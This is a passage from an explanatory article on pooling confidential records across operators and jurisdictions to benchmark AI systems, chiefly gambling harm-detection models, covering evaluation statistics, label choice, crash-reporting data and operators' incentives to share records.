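# Pooling sensitive data across jurisdictions to evaluate AI systems: data trusts, research institutes and mandated submission

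## Why testing an AI system can require records from many operators

Pooling sensitive data to evaluate AI means combining confidential records from several organisations, often in several countries, so that someone independent can measure how well an AI system works. It is needed when several operators each hold part of the evidence. An operator is any company or public service that runs an activity and holds its records, such as a hospital with its scans, a carmaker with its crash reports or a betting firm with its customers' accounts. Gambling is a clear example, because betting firms already depend on AI to protect customers and nobody can yet say whose AI does it well.

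Player risk detection systems use an account's records (deposits, stakes, losses, hours of play) to estimate whether its holder is coming to harm, so that the gambling operator can send a message, contact the customer or block the account. *Duty of care, data science, and gambling harm* (Marionneau, Ristolainen and Roukka, 2025) reports that at least 11 European countries have some legal duty of care of this sort. The paper reviewed 31 academic studies and 11 commercial systems, six belonging to operators and five to vendors, but could not assess the commercial systems because their public descriptions offered little beyond generalities and promotion.

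The companies do publish accuracy percentages. *The Need for Benchmarks to Advance AI-Enabled Player Risk Detection in Gambling* (Ghaharian, Dragicevic and colleagues, 2025) quotes claims of over 80% from Sustainable Interaction, 87% from Mindway AI and over 90% from Entain, the betting group that owns Ladbrokes and Coral. These figures can't be used to rank the systems because they measure different things.

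### What the percentages measure

To score a system, an evaluator needs a label for each player. The label records the true outcome, which the evaluator compares with the system's output. Accuracy is the share of players the system classifies correctly. Ghaharian and colleagues show that high accuracy can mean little, because if 10% of players have a problem, a system that flags no one is 90% accurate.

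That 10% is the base rate, the share of a population that has the condition the system looks for. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, which for the do-nothing system is zero. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the system correctly leaves unflagged, and here the do-nothing system scores a perfect 100%. Precision is the share of flagged players who are true cases. It depends on the population as well as on the system. With sensitivity $s$, specificity $t$ and base rate $b$,

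$$\text{precision}=\frac{s\,b}{s\,b+(1-t)(1-b)}$$

The base rate of problem gambling varies widely between groups. Ghaharian and colleagues cite estimates of 1.4% for adults worldwide and about 16% for people who play online casino games or slots. The rate in a study sample can be higher still. In *Using artificial intelligence algorithms to predict self-reported problem gambling*, Auer and Griffiths (2023) found that 248 of the 945 casino players they surveyed (26%) scored as probable problem gamblers. The table shows how a hypothetical system with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would perform on 10,000 people from each group.

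| Group | Base rate | True cases flagged | Others flagged | Precision | Accuracy | Accuracy if no one is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults worldwide | 1.4% | 126 | 986 | 11% | 90% | 98.6% |
| Online casino or slots players | 16% | 1,440 | 840 | 63% | 90% | 84% |
| Auer and Griffiths' survey sample | 26% | 2,340 | 740 | 76% | 90% | 74% |

An advertiser could truthfully claim "90% accurate" for any of the three rows, even though almost nine in ten of the people the system flags in the top row have no problem.

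Real claims are harder to interpret than the imaginary one. Mindway AI's *The secret to our award-winning software* describes the company's product as detecting at least 87% of the at-risk and problem cases that a human expert would detect. This figure is sensitivity rather than accuracy, with an expert's opinion as the label, so a system that flagged every customer would score 100%. A testing laboratory checked the product on a sample in 2020, according to the trade outlet InterGame. Of the players whom human assessors had judged potential problem gamblers, the product put at least 88.5% in the same category, and at least 99% in either that category or the milder "at-risk" one. Counting the milder category as a hit therefore raises the score by about ten points. InterGame did not report a false-alarm rate. Entain (2022) told the London Stock Exchange that a consultancy had assessed its model's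 accuracy at more than 90%, but did not define accuracy, the label or the sample.

*Revolutionizing Responsible Gaming* (2026), a conference paper from the sports data company Sportradar and a Zurich university, reports 96.8% accuracy and 92.2% sensitivity on 145,545 players, but neither precision nor the base rate. With those figures, precision would be about 23% if 1% of the players were true cases, and about 79% if 10% were. The model also learned to predict which players operators would exclude, so a player in trouble whom the operator never noticed counts as healthy.

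Researchers do not agree on how to label gambling harm either. In *AI and Player Risk Identification and Response*, a 2025 report for the Massachusetts gambling regulator, Ghaharian, Soligo and Bischoff examined 43 predictive studies. Fifteen used self-exclusion (a player's own request to be barred), nine used account closure, ten used risk scores set by an operator or system, and eleven used validated questionnaires such as the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI). Each label has a known flaw. For example, some people bar themselves for reasons other than harm, and questionnaire answers depend on players being honest.

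The University of Sydney's *Predicting problem gambling among online sports and race bettors* reports all four measures for models that its researchers tested on 1,470 customers of two Australian betting sites, with PGSI scores as the label. Sensitivity ranged from 65% to 76%, specificity from 71% to 84%, and accuracy from 71% to 81%. Precision ranged from 33% to 50%, so at least half of the customers the models flagged were not at high risk. These figures look worse than the vendors', but the models may well be better than the vendors' systems. Finding out would require running both on the same records.

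### Why one operator's records are not enough

Other branches of AI settle such questions with a benchmark, which combines a standard dataset, a defined task and an agreed measure of success so that anyone can compare systems on equal terms. An early example is MNIST, a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, each labelled with the correct number. Before it appeared in 1998, researchers working on digit recognition used incompatible collections and could not track progress. The closest equivalent in gambling is a set of accounts from the European betting site bwin, some of which are recorded as closed because of "gambling problems". Several research groups have used it, but it is old and comes from a single operator.

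A system that does well on one operator's customers may do badly on another's, so a better evaluation from one large operator would help but would not be enough. Ghaharian and colleagues cite evidence that risk profiles carry over poorly between brands and over time. Rules and products also differ. In Australia, players can cancel a withdrawal and keep betting with the money, and a model may learn to treat this as a strong warning sign. Great Britain has banned the feature, so the sign never appears there. Better reporting by each company would not solve this, because no method exists for converting a score from one setting into its equivalent in another.

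Customers also gamble with more than one operator. The PGSI label covers all of a person's gambling, but an operator's records cover only the part done with that operator. To test how much the missing information matters, the Sydney team added two survey answers to the account data: how many betting accounts a customer held and how satisfied the customer was with their gambling. A summary score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect then rose from about 0.75 to 0.85. Most of the increase came from the satisfaction answer, so linking accounts alone may help less than the increase suggests. Pooling also helps where true cases are rare, because a small operator may not have enough of them for a test.

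Shared records remain scarce. Only four of the 31 studies that Marionneau and colleagues reviewed gave open access to their data. In many of the others, a gambling company had refused permission to share it. An operator choosing between systems is left to "build, buy, and apply them all", as Ghaharian and colleagues put it.

### Testing and training

Training uses records to build or adjust a system, and evaluation uses them to score a finished one. A pooled dataset can serve either purpose, and Ghaharian and colleagues want theirs to serve both. But the same record cannot safely be used for both on the same system. A developer who has seen the answers can tune the system to them, and its score is then a poor guide to how it will perform on new customers. Evaluators therefore keep a hidden test set of labelled records that developers never see.

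What the pooling body (whichever institution assembles the records or controls access to them) has to ask for depends on whether the records will be used for testing or training. Training requires giving developers or their software access over many rounds of adjustment, while a test can be run in a closed setting that releases only a few numbers. A betting firm that contributes records to a test helps everyone learn which systems work, but if its records are used for training, they may improve a rival's product. Permission for one use may not cover the other, so the body has to settle the purpose before it collects anything.

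### What makes the records sensitive

Gambling accounts show when an identifiable person plays, how much they lose and sometimes that they have asked for help. The usual precaution is to pseudonymise the data by replacing names and other direct identifiers with codes, although someone could still reverse those codes.

Replacing customers' names with codes does not protect an operator's trade secrets. A competitor could still learn from the file which customers bring in most of the money, which bonuses keep them and how the operator's risk markers work. Sharing only aggregate results protects those secrets better, provided that nobody can trace a figure back to one firm.

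Records can also expose wrongdoing or a weakness in security. In March 2025 the UK Gambling Commission fined Corbett Bookmakers about £0.7 million, partly because the firm had failed to identify a customer who staked £23,674 in 13 days as possibly at risk. A good test set needs accounts like that one, but they are also evidence against the operator that hands them over. One expert told Ghaharian, Soligo and Bischoff that operators may fear losing control of data once a regulator has it, and then being punished or having their reputation damaged. Outsiders can also exploit records, since an AI developer's incident log can show an attacker which safeguards failed. The risk from this kind of exposure depends on who may see the records and what they may do about what they find, so neither pseudonyms nor a promise of commercial secrecy deals with it.

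### The 2025 proposal

The paper by Ghaharian and colleagues, released in November 2025 and published in the Journal of Gambling Studies in 2026, outlines a suite of benchmarks rather than a single test. The datasets vary by the period of play they cover (sessions, days or months), how heavily the players are engaged, and the type of gambling. The paper describes four examples. A universal dataset covers all periods, engagement levels and types of gambling, for operators that run one model across all their customers. A second covers only lottery players, and a third covers long-standing, highly engaged players, whose records are richest. The fourth tests whether a system can use a player's first seven days of data to predict harm at six months, which is closest to what prevention requires.

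The paper would allow several definitions of harm to coexist rather than choose one as the true definition, and each dataset would include an explanation of how its labels were decided. It also recommends regular updates, since new products and rules change how people gamble, and warns against reducing the results to a league table.

They set out four ways to check a developer's results:

- Peer review of a published paper is rigorous but slow, and papers differ in what they report.
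- Handing over the full code lets the benchmark's owners reproduce everything, at the cost of the developer's secrets.
- Developers can run their systems themselves and submit only predictions, which the owners score against hidden labels. The code stays private, but the owners cannot know how the developer produced the predictions.
- Developers can submit a sealed, runnable copy of the system, which the owners run on a hidden test set. This takes more engineering and closes that gap.

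The last route looks the strongest for sensitive records, because the data need never reach the developer.

This is still only a proposal. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), co-written by Simo Dragicevic, who founded the detection vendor BetBuddy, says the industry still lacks a "yardstick". Much depends on who would run one. According to the proposal, a regulator can legally compel every licensed operator to submit standardised data, which would make the dataset comprehensive and consistent. A neutral international research institute or data trust "is not constrained by jurisdictional borders" and could combine records from many countries.

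A regulator has power only over the firms it licenses, and one expert in the Massachusetts report said that 30% of operators in Sweden were unlicensed. Even after the UK Gambling Commission helped to obtain account data from seven large operators, barriers limited what outside researchers could use. An institute or trust can work across borders, but the operators that supply it must still follow the laws of the countries where they work, and it cannot make any of them take part.

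### Three ways to assemble the records

A data trust, in the strict sense, has independent trustees who manage data under binding duties to named beneficiaries, who might be the players, the operators or the public. The main one is a fiduciary duty, which legally requires the trustees to act loyally and carefully in the beneficiaries' interest. The trustees decide who may test which system on the records and on what terms. Some writers use the term loosely for any governed data sharing.

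A research institute can act as an independent third party that receives competitors' confidential data and returns only aggregate results. It also has analysts and is used to publishing. Gambling companies have already donated records to universities, including the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, which released a dataset of payment transactions. However, donors choose which records to give and can stop giving them.

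Mandated submission legally requires operators to deliver specified records to a regulator or make them available, so operators cannot choose whether to share them. A regulator that holds the data may build systems as well as test other people's. Spain's gambling regulator, for example, has a mandate to build one detection model for every licensed operator.

These arrangements can be combined. Massachusetts law requires casinos to give anonymised customer-tracking data to the state's gambling regulator, which must make it available to qualified researchers. A legislature could also require operators to submit their records to trustees, and an institute could run the tests.

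## How much data is enough, and how differing records become one test set

A pooled test set needs enough true cases to measure a system's sensitivity, drawn from enough operators for the result to hold elsewhere. The pooling body can estimate both numbers before requesting any records. Making the records consistent in meaning takes longer.

### Counting true cases

Only true cases help to measure sensitivity. If a test set contains $n$ of them and the system flags each with probability $s$, the measured share varies from sample to sample with a standard error of $\sqrt{s(1-s)/n}$. In about 95% of samples it falls within $z=1.96$ standard errors of the true value. Setting that distance equal to the margin of error $d$ that the evaluator will accept, and solving for $n$, gives

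$$n=\frac{z^2\,s(1-s)}{d^2}$$

Estimating a sensitivity of 0.80 with a margin of 5 percentage points requires 246 true cases. Dividing 246 by the base rate gives the number of people an evaluator would have to sample at random to find that many cases. This is about 17,600 people at the worldwide adult rate of 1.4%, but only about 1,540 at the 16% rate among online casino and slots players. Halving the margin to 2.5 points quadruples the number of cases and both sample sizes.

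A dataset with many rows can still have too few true cases to evaluate a system precisely. Ghaharian and colleagues invented a casino dataset with 105,677 sessions from 5,465 players to illustrate the format of their benchmark. Each player has only one label, so the number of true cases depends on the number of players, not sessions. At a base rate of 1.4%, the dataset would contain about 77 true cases, enough to measure a sensitivity of 0.80 to within 9 percentage points. At 16%, it would contain about 874, and the margin would be under 3 points.

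An evaluator can save effort by including every known true case and only a sample of everyone else. This doesn't change sensitivity or specificity, but it inflates precision. A system with sensitivity 0.80 and specificity 0.90 has a precision of about 10% at the 1.4% base rate and 60% at the 16% rate, but 89% in a test set where half the players are true cases. The evaluator therefore has to calculate precision from the real base rate. Specificity also has to be measured closely, because at the 1.4% rate, raising it from 0.85 to 0.95 lifts precision from 7% to 19%. This sampling method works only if the true cases are known before the sample is chosen. They are known if self-exclusion defines a true case, but not if the definition depends on a questionnaire that hasn't been sent out.

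Ranking systems takes fewer records if they are all tested on the same ones. Suppose one system catches 85% of true cases and another catches 80%, and their results differ on 15% of those cases. Measuring the gap to within 5 percentage points takes about 227 true cases if both systems are tested on the same ones. If each system has a separate test set, each set needs about 442.

### More operators or more records

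The formula treats every true case as separate evidence. But customers of one operator share its products, rules and recording practices, so a system that misses one of them is more likely to miss the others. The intraclass correlation, $\rho$, measures this resemblance. It is 0 if two customers of the same operator are no more alike than any other two, and 1 if they are interchangeable.

With $m$ true cases from each operator, every case shares some of its information with $m-1$ others. The variance of the estimate grows by a factor known as the design effect:

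$$\text{design effect}=1+(m-1)\rho$$

Dividing the number of cases by this factor gives the equivalent number of independent cases. The table shows the result for 5,000 true cases with $\rho=0.02$. The last column gives the upper limit for each number of operators, which is that number divided by $\rho$, however many cases each operator supplies.

| Operators | True cases from each | Design effect | Worth in independent cases | Upper limit |
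|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 100.98 | 50 | 50 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 20.98 | 238 | 250 |
| 50 | 100 | 2.98 | about 1,680 | 2,500 |
| 500 | 10 | 1.18 | about 4,240 | 25,000 |

So 5,000 true cases from five operators provide slightly less information than the 246 independent cases that the sensitivity estimate requires. Five operators would need to supply about 15,000 cases in total to meet that requirement, while fifty would need to supply only about 270. Synthetic records, which a computer generates to imitate real ones, can't raise the limit set by the number of operators, because they carry no information about operators missing from the original data.

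The value of 0.02 is an assumption, but not an extreme one. If a system's average sensitivity is 80%, sensitivity would vary between operators with a standard deviation of about 5.7 percentage points, so most operators would see a sensitivity between 69% and 91%.

The calculation also assumes that each operator supplies the same number of cases and that the operators are a random sample of all those to which the result should apply. Real contributions would be uneven, which makes them less informative, and volunteers are not a random sample. With only five operators, the multiplier should also be 2.78 rather than 1.96. The larger figure comes from the t distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in estimating the spread between operators from so few of them.

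The adjustment is unnecessary if the question is only how well a system works at those five firms. A regulator concerned only with the five operators it licenses can count all 5,000 cases at close to full value. An international institute drawing conclusions about operators in general still has to make the adjustment.

### How systems perform at new sites

Direct evidence from gambling is limited, but it suggests that models perform somewhat worse in a country they weren't trained on. In *Using Artificial Intelligence Algorithms to Predict Self-Reported Problem Gambling Among Online Casino Gamblers*, Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues (2024) trained five kinds of model on players from two countries and tested them on players from a third. They then retrained the models on 70% of all the players and tested them on the rest. The table shows the best area under the curve (AUC) in each test. AUC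 is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen player who reported problem gambling a higher score than a randomly chosen player who didn't. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Country | Players | Problem gamblers | Best AUC, country left out of training | Best AUC, country included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada (Ontario) | 105 | 37 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Great Britain | 1,285 | 339 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
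| Spain | 353 | 102 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

Adding local players to the training data raised the best score by about 0.05 in each country, but it is hard to know how much of that gain is real. Four of the five models did worse on Canadians once Canadians were in the training data, which could be due to chance with only 37 true cases. Leaving out Great Britain also removed three-quarters of the players, leaving only 458 to train on, so some of the British gap may come from the smaller training set rather than from differences between countries.

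In *Evaluating the generalizability of payment behavioral profiles across gambling brands*, Ghaharian, Abarbanel and colleagues (2024) tested whether patterns of deposits and withdrawals carry over from one brand to another. They sorted 2,286 customers of a casino brand into five groups with a clustering algorithm, which groups similar customers without using labels, and then looked for the same groups among 5,580 customers of a sports-betting brand. Two large low-risk groups reappeared, but three smaller groups that seemed to be at risk reappeared only in part. Nobody had checked whether the people in these smaller groups were coming to harm. In *Payment Profiles*, a thesis on the same data, Ghaharian (2022) reports that the low-risk groups held 88% of the casino customers and the two smallest groups about 2% and 1%, or a few dozen people each. The patterns that a detection system most needs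 were the least stable, although groups that small would be unstable anyway.

In a larger test, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*). They trained a model to detect pneumonia using X-rays from two of the systems. It scored an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two and 0.815 on X-rays from the third.

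The study also showed that pooling can inflate a system's score. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the X-rays from one of the two hospital systems used for training and in 1.2% from the other. Ranking every X-ray by the hospital system it came from, without looking at the lungs, gave an AUC of 0.861. The same could happen with betting accounts if one operator's customers have a much higher base rate than another's, because an AI system can then score well on the pooled file by recognising the operator. An evaluator can prevent this by comparing players only with others at the same operator, and by publishing each operator's result (under a code name if necessary) next to the average.

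### Turning many formats into one

Harmonisation, the work of making records from different sources comparable, starts with a data dictionary that lists every field with its name, meaning, unit and permitted values. The dictionary has to reconcile different names for the same thing. Ghaharian and colleagues note that one operator's "stake" is another's "amount", and a "bonus stake" may be a "free stake" elsewhere. It also has to cover raw events such as single bets and deposits, because each developer will want to calculate its own indicators, and existing detection models use anything from fewer than ten to more than a hundred. Finally, it must distinguish customers who never did something from those who had no chance to do it. For example, a British customer with no cancelled withdrawals had no chance to cancel one, whereas an Australian customer did.

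Some operators record a winning bet as a positive number and others as a negative one, and a bet that combines several events may occupy one row or several. Amounts need one currency and times need one time zone. Derived quantities, such as the number of sessions, also need a shared rule. Hopfgartner and colleagues treated bets as part of one session if no more than 15 minutes separated them. Under that rule, bets at 20:00, 20:10 and 20:30 make two sessions, while a 30-minute rule would make them one. This matters because deposits per session was among their best predictors of a gambling problem. The pooling body is safer collecting the raw events and applying one rule itself than accepting each operator's session count.

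The same person may appear in several operators' files. In *Across the Bettor-Verse*, Ghaharian, Peterson and colleagues (2025) studied the bank transactions of about 1.03 million users of a British credit-scoring service. The median gambler among them had paid two gambling merchants in 2022, so at least half had used more than one. A duplicate counts one person's troubles twice. It also spoils a hidden test set if a developer has already trained on that person's account with another firm.

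Operators can find duplicates without exchanging names by using the same secret key to turn each customer's name and date of birth into a code, so that one person gets the same code everywhere. Misspellings will still hide some matches. The body can then put all of a person's accounts in the same set, either training or test. It should probably still score each account separately, since an operator's own system would have only that account's data.

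The body also has to fix which days of play a system may use, and when the label applies. If the label is self-exclusion, the records must stop before the day of exclusion, or the sudden end of play will reveal the label. The rule for including players matters just as much. An earlier study of 9,145 customers of Loto-Québec's website reached an AUC of 0.84 using twelve months of records, but it included anyone who had placed at least one bet in that year. Hopfgartner and colleagues suspect that many of these customers had barely played, which would have made them easy to tell apart from problem gamblers. Their own study used the 30 days before each player answered the questionnaire. A benchmark could store a full year of records and derive the shorter windows from it, so that developers with different methods can use the same players.

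All these decisions change the scores, so the body needs to publish the decisions with a version number. Ghaharian and colleagues suggest introducing each dataset in a peer-reviewed paper, partly because existing data repositories rarely check the quality of what they host.

### Self-exclusion or a questionnaire

The label is the hardest thing to harmonise. Self-exclusion is an easy label to obtain, because every licensed operator that offers it has a record of it, but it is a poor proxy for harm. Hopfgartner and colleagues cite a study of 7,732 players who excluded themselves, in which half had played for less than a week beforehand and 19% for less than a day.

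They also cite a French study of online gamblers that compared self-exclusion with scores on a questionnaire, the Problem Gambling Severity Index. Among players whose answers indicated a gambling problem, 31% had temporarily excluded themselves at least once, compared with 4% of the others. If the same shares held in a group where 16% of players had a gambling problem, a system that flagged exactly the players identified by the questionnaire would score only 60% for sensitivity and 31% for precision against self-exclusion labels.

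The questionnaire is closer to measuring what a detection system is meant to detect, but reliable answers are scarce. Of the 6,352 players who completed it in the study by Hopfgartner and colleagues, implausibly many scored the maximum of 27. The researchers concluded that many had clicked through without reading, and removed everyone who took less than a minute to answer the nine questions. That left 1,743 players, 478 of whom scored 8 or more, the usual threshold for problem gambling. A body that needs 246 true cases may therefore have to collect several thousand questionnaires, even from a group with a high base rate. Players may also be less frank when the operator itself is asking. The threshold also needs to be agreed, because the invented dataset in the benchmark proposal counts anyone who scores 5 or more as at risk.

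A pooling body can offer both labels if it keeps them as separate tests. In a combined test, if one operator supplied self-exclusions and another supplied questionnaire scores, a system's result would depend on how many records came from each.

### Why compliance records may not support comparisons

Regulators already hold large collections of records, but a pooling body that uses them unchanged can run into problems, as American crash reports show. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, has required named companies to report certain crashes. The requirement covers automated driving systems, which do all of the driving in at least some conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human supervises.

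NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the current rules and took effect on 16 June 2025. It covers a crash if the automation was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began. Companies have five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an air bag, or involves hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the five-day rule also applies if a vehicle needs towing. Less serious crashes involving those systems go into monthly reports, mainly if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Late or untruthful reporting can cost up to $27,874 per violation per day.

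Even with such penalties, the reports can't show which system is safest. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page that publishes the data, says companies do not have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. If one company's cars had 40 crashes in 20 million miles and another's had 10 in 2 million, the first would have 2 crashes per million miles and the second 5, but the public file would contain only the crash counts.

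Differences in how companies record crashes make this worse. A company whose cars transmit data after every impact learns about more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain, so the company with better monitoring can appear less safe. A fair comparison would also need to include the version of the automation and whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, but these are two of the three fields that companies may ask NHTSA to keep confidential. The figures are also not consistent over time, because the requirement to report every crash of an automated driving system, however slight, ended in June 2025.

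The order can still serve its purpose. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explain that it is meant to help the agency find defects that warrant investigation. A single report can be enough for that.

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) generalises from this case and from California's reports of "disengagements" during tests of self-driving cars. Developers there chose their own vehicles, routes and testing strategies, so disengagement rates partly reflect those choices. The paper proposes that an evaluator write an "evaluation contract" before interpreting such data. The contract begins with the claim the evaluator wants to make, then states what evidence would support it. Each of its five parts guards against one kind of mismatch between data and claim. The table applies these parts to the crash reports and to a pooled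 test of gambling systems.

| Mismatch | What the contract must settle | US crash reports | Pooled gambling test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construct | Which ability the evaluator wants to measure, and why the outcome represents it | A crash count is not a measure of safe driving | Whether self-exclusion represents harm |
| Exposure | How many opportunities there were for the event | No mileage or fleet size | How many customers the system screened |
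| Domain | The conditions to which the claim applies | Roads, weather and traffic differ between companies | Products, countries and types of player |
| Capture | How events come to be in the data | Some cars transmit crash data and others do not | Which players received the questionnaire, and who answered |
| Governance | Who controls access, chooses the comparison and can check the result | Companies hold the mileage | Who selected the records, and whether an outsider can repeat the test |

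Lin and colleagues offer the contract as a concept and have not tried it on a real evaluation. A careful statistician would already ask about most of what it covers. Governance is the most useful addition for a pooling body, because the organisation with the best evidence often has a stake in the result. Their example is an analysis by Waymo, the robotaxi company, of 7.14 million of its driverless miles. Waymo knew its own mileage, so it could compare its crash rate with that of human drivers, which nobody could do from the public reports. But outsiders had to rely on the company's choice of data and comparison. Lin and colleagues would still let operators do such work, but they ask for published methods, independent replication and controlled access to the underlying records.

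Measuring the rate of a rare event takes a lot of driving, even when the mileage is known. If a fleet drives $M$ miles without a death, the 95% upper limit on its death rate is roughly $3/M$. Showing that the rate is below one per 100 million miles would therefore take about 300 million miles without a death. Few companies can reach that alone, which is an argument for pooling. Carmakers already share some vehicle data through a partnership called PARTS.

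NHTSA may eventually collect the missing mileage. The 2025 order requires crash reports for three years, until April 2028, and in 2026 the agency asked for another three years' clearance to collect them. Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements* describes a plan to turn the order into a permanent regulation and consider making companies report fleet numbers and miles travelled. The federal agenda of planned rules, published by the White House budget office (OMB), lists a separate project on repeatable tests for automated driving and measures to track its safety. Mileage would make it possible to calculate crash rates, but a company that never hears about some of its crashes would still look safer than it is.

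## Why operators hold back their data, and what changes their incentives

An operator that would benefit from a common test still has reasons to withhold its records. Preparing them costs money, sharing them may help a rival or a regulator's investigators, and the operator can read the published results whether or not it contributed. Voluntary pools do sometimes form, as PARTS did among carmakers in the United States, so operators' reluctance can change, and much of it depends on what happens to those that stay out.

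### A ten-operator example

Suppose ten operators could each contribute records to a shared test. An operator that contributes loses 3 units of value in staff time and secrecy, and improves the test by an amount worth 1 unit to each of the ten. The contributor ends up 2 units worse off, even though the ten operators together end up 7 units better off.

If all ten operators contribute, each gets 10 and gives up 3, for a net gain of 7. An operator that stays out while the other nine contribute gets 9 and gives up nothing. Staying out is better by 2 whatever the others do, so if each operator acts only in its own interest, nobody contributes and everyone gets 0. Economists call this a public-goods problem. The table shows what one operator would get under different rules.

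| Rule | It contributes, and so do the other nine | It stays out, the other nine contribute | It contributes alone | Nobody contributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 7 | 9 | −2 | 0 |
| No test unless all ten contribute | 7 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| The same, with pledges before any work starts | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only contributors may use the test | 7 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Expected penalty of 3 for staying out | 7 | 6 | −2 | −3 |

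Requiring a minimum number of contributors prevents free riding. If the test can't run without all ten operators, each does better by contributing as long as the others do too. But if one drops out, the rest have each spent 3 for nothing. Contributing is therefore worthwhile only if an operator sees a better than 30% chance that all nine others will follow through, which means a chance of about 88% for each if they decide independently. Game theorists call this an assurance problem. The pooling body can solve it by collecting pledges first and asking for records only once all ten have signed.

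But requiring all ten operators to contribute gives each of them a veto, and a lower minimum brings back some of the free riding. With a minimum of six, the sixth contributor gains 3 by joining. A seventh would get 4 by joining and 6 by staying out, so every operator would prefer to be one of the four that stay out.

Letting only contributors use the test also works, and joining is then worthwhile once three others have joined. Cifas, a British fraud-prevention service whose members include banks, insurers and lenders, similarly requires members to file their own fraud cases to use everyone else's, according to Payment Expert's *Why Britain's gambling operators share health data between rivals but not fraud* (2026). A pooling body could apply the same rule to access to the test, but not to results that it publishes.

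A mandate adds a penalty for holding back data. If the expected penalty is above 2, contributing is the better choice whatever the others do, so no operator has to trust the others to contribute. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance that the regulator imposes it. If the regulator catches and fines only half of the operators that hold back, the fine has to exceed 4.

In practice, contributing costs some operators more than others. Suppose one operator's files include an account like the one that led to Corbett Bookmakers' fine, and the operator expects contributing to cost it another 5 in fines and claims. It would then lose 7 by contributing, so an expected penalty of 3 wouldn't persuade it to contribute. A regulator could raise the expected penalty above 7, or promise not to use the records against the operator. The promise would bring the loss back to 2 but might let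 misconduct go unpunished.

### Why silence does not expose a weak system

Vendors and operators also choose which results to publish. In theory, that choice shouldn't protect a weak system for long, as Sanford Grossman showed in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News* (1981). For example, five vendors might have systems with sensitivities of 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50%, and buyers might know these figures but not which vendor has which system. If all five stay silent, buyers assume each system has the average sensitivity, 70%, so the best vendor gains by publishing. That lowers the average of the other four to 65%, so the 80% vendor publishes too, and so on until only the worst vendor is silent and buyers can infer that its system's sensitivity is 50%.

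This works only if buyers know that a vendor who reports no score is hiding one, and in gambling they don't. Ghaharian and colleagues point out that a company may leave a model's performance unreported for privacy reasons or because the model is poor, and outsiders can't tell which. Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) showed that firms with bad news can stay silent if outsiders are unsure whether they have anything to disclose.

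The vendors' scores must also be comparable, which today's advertised percentages are not, and buyers must care about accuracy. Ghaharian and colleagues suggest that some operators may choose a system for its cost and ease of integration, in which case its vendor loses no sales by withholding its accuracy scores.

Buyers may not be suspicious enough when a seller withholds information. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin gave one player a secret number, which the player could reveal truthfully or withhold. A second player then guessed the number, and the first earned more for a higher guess. The second players guessed too high when the number was withheld, so players with low numbers gained by hiding them.

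A pooled test would provide a common score, but the body would have to name every system it tested. Otherwise a developer could take the test privately and publish only a good result. Similarly, an operator that picks which accounts to hand over can leave out the customers it failed to notice.

### Evidence from credit registers

Lenders have faced a similar choice for much longer. A credit register collects records of debts and repayments from many lenders. Some are private bureaus that lenders usually join by choice, and others are public registers that a central bank requires lenders to report to.

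In *Information Sharing in Credit Markets* (1993), Marco Pagano and Tullio Jappelli modelled banks that know the borrowers in their own town but not the people who move in from elsewhere. If the banks share records, each can tell which newcomers are good credit risks. Sharing is worth more when people move often and when borrowers differ widely in risk. But a bank that shares its records gives up its advantage over rivals in judging its existing customers. That loss grows if new competitors can easily enter the market, so the model predicts voluntary sharing where borrowers are mobile and banks face little threat from new competitors.

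Gambling customers are mobile. British online gamblers hold three accounts on average, according to the Gambling Commission's *An update on the Single Customer View industry challenge* (2021). But a lender that learns about a bad borrower avoids a loss, while a betting firm that learns a customer is in trouble may have to give up revenue. An operator gains even less from a pool built only to test AI systems, because it learns nothing about any particular customer.

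Payment fraud resembles lending more closely, since a shared record of stolen cards would save every operator money. Yet Payment Expert reports that British gambling operators have no such system, although they share health-related data even though sharing it loses them customers. No operator has publicly explained why. Payment Expert suggests the reasons are commercial, because firms compete on fraud prevention and the payment companies that see fraud across the whole market already sell fraud scores based on it. The health scheme also had a regulator pushing for it.

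Researchers disagree on whether private or public credit registers work better. *Information Sharing, Lending and Defaults* (Jappelli and Pagano, 2002) found more bank lending and lower credit risk in countries where lenders share information, whether privately or publicly. *Private Credit in 129 Countries* (Djankov, McLiesh and Shleifer, 2007) concluded that public registers help credit markets in developing countries. But *The Impact of Credit Information Sharing Reforms on Firm Financing* (Martínez Pería and Singh, 2014), a study of firms in 63 countries, found that access to finance improved after a private bureau opened and found no robust effect for public registers.

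This evidence doesn't allow a clean comparison of voluntary and compulsory sharing, because governments have tended to set up public registers where private bureaus were missing and creditors had weak legal rights. Central banks also built many of the registers to supervise banks, and often left out small loans.

Forcing operators to share data can also distort it. *Information Sharing and Rating Manipulation* (Giannetti, Liberti and Sturgess, 2017) studied banks that had to start sharing their credit ratings of borrowers with competitors. Before rivals could see the ratings, banks downgraded some of their good customers to make them less attractive to poach. They also upgraded weak customers who owed money to several banks, so that the other lenders wouldn't rush to pull out. A betting operator under a mandate could manipulate its own risk scores in the same way, which is another reason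 to collect raw bets and deposits.

### Fear of enforcement and lawsuits

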